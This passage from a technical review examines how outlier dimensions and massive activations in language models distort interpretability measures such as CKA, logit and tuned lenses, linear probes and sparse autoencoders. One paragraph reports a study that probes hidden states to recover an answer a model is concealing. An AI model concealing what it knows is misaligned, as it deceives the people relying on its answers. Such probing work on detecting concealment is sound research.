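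OLMo-2-7B has almost no spike at the first token, but it is still 35% to 41% below the reference in these tests. All sixteen models were below the reference after scaling the tokens and after removing the top component. So the first token changes the size of the effect but doesn't explain it.

Another of the study's checks, replacing CKA with cosine similarity, is weaker than it seems because it leaves the outliers in place, so the two measures could share an error. Qwen3.5-9B also drops from third of seven models under CKA to last under cosine similarity, although the paper reports that both measures give the same ordering.

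The study's random-weight models are a better test, since outlier dimensions develop during training. OLMo-2-7B has an effective depth of about 1.15 with either trained or random weights, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1.48 trained and 1.11 random. A low effective depth therefore doesn't require outliers or anything else the model has learned. Gahtan and colleagues attribute the low values to the running sum and to correlated updates, and reject the interpretation that models waste most of their layers.

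### Lenses and probes

Outliers also affect tools for reading predictions or facts from hidden states. The logit lens applies the model's final normalization and unembedding matrix to the hidden state of an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. Normalization partly protects against outliers by limiting the size of any value, but it preserves the proportions between values.

With the LLaMA2-7B figures used earlier, a token has one value of 2,600 and an ordinary part of length 12.8. Rescaling the whole vector to length 64 shrinks the ordinary part to length 0.3. A block near the end of the model would have cancelled the large value before normalization, but the logit lens skips that block.

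Belrose et al. (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens systematically favors some tokens. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average predictions differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, compared with only 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model. The paper names rogue dimensions as one possible source of the lens's errors, alongside a more gradual change in how layers represent information, but doesn't measure how much each contributes.

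The tuned lens first transforms the hidden state $h$ into $Ah+b$, with a separate matrix $A$ and vector $b$ for each layer. Training adjusts both so that the lens's output matches the model's final predictions. The matrix can shrink an outlier and the vector can supply a missing offset, so the tuned lens is better protected against these problems than the logit lens.

That protection depends on the layer. Two outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 of Pythia 12B. A lens trained on a layer with these dimensions did worse on a layer without them than the other way round. The loss from moving a lens between layers also correlated at −0.78 with the similarity of the layers' covariance matrices. The same two dimensions dominate the covariance and probably affect the lens, so transfer loss and covariance similarity are not independent evidence of where processing changes.

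A mass-mean probe is a linear probe whose weights are the difference between the average vectors of two classes. It scores a new vector by taking its dot product with those weights. Suppose that 100 dimensions each have a standard deviation of 1 and averages that differ by 0.5 between the classes. Together they separate the classes' scores by 25. If an outlier dimension has a standard deviation of 100 and no real difference between the classes, its averages will still differ by about 14 by chance with 100 examples per class. The outlier dimension then adds noise to the scores with a standard deviation of about 1,400, far larger than the separation of 25.

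*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses such a probe to find the correct answer to a multiple-choice question when the model is concealing it. Standardizing the dimensions raised the recognition score on Gemma-3 from 0.389 to 0.735. A logistic probe, which learns its weights, gave similar results on the standardized data.

A probe can learn to give an uninformative outlier dimension little weight, which limits the outlier's influence. This fits the earlier finding that classifiers trained on eight models hardly changed when Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction. This protection is incomplete if training penalizes large weights, because a dimension with small values needs a large weight for its information to affect the result.

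### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers commonly judge sparse autoencoders by how much variance they explain and by how much the model's loss rises when one feature is removed. These measures are very different, but they share a confounder. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for GPT-2 looked successful on both. They explained 99.6% of the variance, and removing a single feature could raise perplexity by 17%.

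The direction of greatest variance distorted both results. If it holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the reported figure. In GPT-2, $w_1$ is 0.97, so the factor is about 33 and the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is about 13%, rather than the reported 0.4%.

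The important features were also unstable. When Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders from different starting points, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features in GPT-2 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

This happens because many combinations of features can reconstruct one direction. Each feature in a combination also points partly in other directions, and these stray parts cancel out until one feature is removed. In four models, removing only the part of the feature outside the dominant direction caused 88% to 100% of the damage caused by removing the whole feature. The damage therefore didn't show that the feature represented something the model uses.

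Delisle and Tan then removed the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and added it back to the output. In the affected models, the share of top features that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Normalizing the activations can also help. For one published GPT-2 autoencoder, in the original space, the unexplained fraction outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the total unexplained fraction, compared with 1.03 times in the normalized space.

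A large mean also stops some sparse autoencoder features from activating. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) divided the length of the mean vector by the length of the vector of standard deviations. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, this ratio had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of features that were never among the strongest at the start of training. A feature that points away from the mean begins with a negative input for every token, and it can recover only after the autoencoder learns to subtract the mean.

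### Tests for a shared confounder

The simplest test is to apply the same correction to the same tokens and recompute every measure. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) did this in a study of how three small language models represent parts of speech. The share of structure due to the interaction between word and class was the same to three decimals with and without standardization (0.095, 0.122 and 0.104), so outlier dimensions didn't produce that result.

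The correction must not determine a measure's value in advance. After whitening, for example, the participation ratio always equals the number of dimensions, so it can't support another measure's result.

Planting an outlier in clean data shows how sensitive each measure is. Lowering the outlier's variance from 100 to 10 gives a CKA of 0.12 and a participation ratio of 697. With a variance of 30, less than 4% of the total, they are 0.54 and 382. Both measures respond strongly to the same small change, so their agreement is weak evidence when an outlier of that size is present. Planting one extreme cell instead of a column would test their sensitivity to massive activations.

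A comparison with a model that lacks outliers is more realistic, but two models usually differ in other ways. Delisle and Tan largely avoid this problem with the image model DINOv2. Its dominant direction held 96.2% of the variance in its image-patch vectors. Adding registers, extra tokens that take over the extreme values, reduced this share to about 4% and nearly eliminated the gap between the autoencoder's total error and its error outside the dominant direction. One version added the registers without retraining the image model.

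*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared the hidden states of language models on reasoning problems. The models were more alike on hard problems than on easy ones by both CKA (0.897 against 0.830) and overlap of nearest neighbors (0.645 against 0.584). This agreement is fairly informative, because neighbor overlap is less sensitive than CKA to a few extreme points. But models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, while trained models had only 0.612. High similarity therefore doesn't require learning, even when two measures agree on it.

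Measures can also disagree in useful ways. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, found an average RSA score of about 0.53 between models over all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 over the closest pairs. Either a few directions shared by the models or real agreement on broad topics could produce this pattern. Repeating the comparison without the largest dimensions would help separate these explanations. The distances between close sentences also vary less, which by itself can lower a correlation.

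Finally, a causal intervention can test whether the measured structure affects the model's output. Usama and Chang removed the directions that best predicted whether an answer was correct, and only 1.5% to 5.5% of predictions changed. The autoencoder results show that an intervention needs its own controls, such as removing the feature's component along the dominant direction separately from the rest of the feature.

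### What if the outlier marks a real change?

An outlier may appear exactly where the model begins to process text differently. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that blocking the massive activation in Llama 3 8B also eliminated the attention sinks at the first token. Correcting every measure for that activation could produce smooth curves that hide a real change in processing.

Another of their results gives this objection some support. The first token's length had an average correlation of 0.58 with the share of heads that have an attention sink. This is weaker than its correlation with entropy, but it is better evidence that processing changes when the activation appears, because the definition of attention weights doesn't include the length.

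In Pythia 12B, the covariance changes abruptly at layer 4, but Belrose and colleagues found that it drifts smoothly from layer to layer once the two outlier dimensions are removed. Both descriptions are accurate, since later blocks receive two large new values while the rest of the representation changes gradually. An outlier can also be part of the computation in the last layer, as Macocco and colleagues showed for dimensions that favor frequent tokens.

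Researchers can keep this information by plotting the outlier's size in each layer next to the corrected measures. If only the uncorrected curves break where the outlier appears, the breaks all reflect the same change in a few dimensions. To claim a wider change in processing, researchers need evidence other than vector size, such as how predictions change when a layer is skipped.

Corrected measures can also all be wrong for the same reason. If five measures show no boundary after the same dimension is removed, their agreement doesn't rule out a boundary in that dimension.
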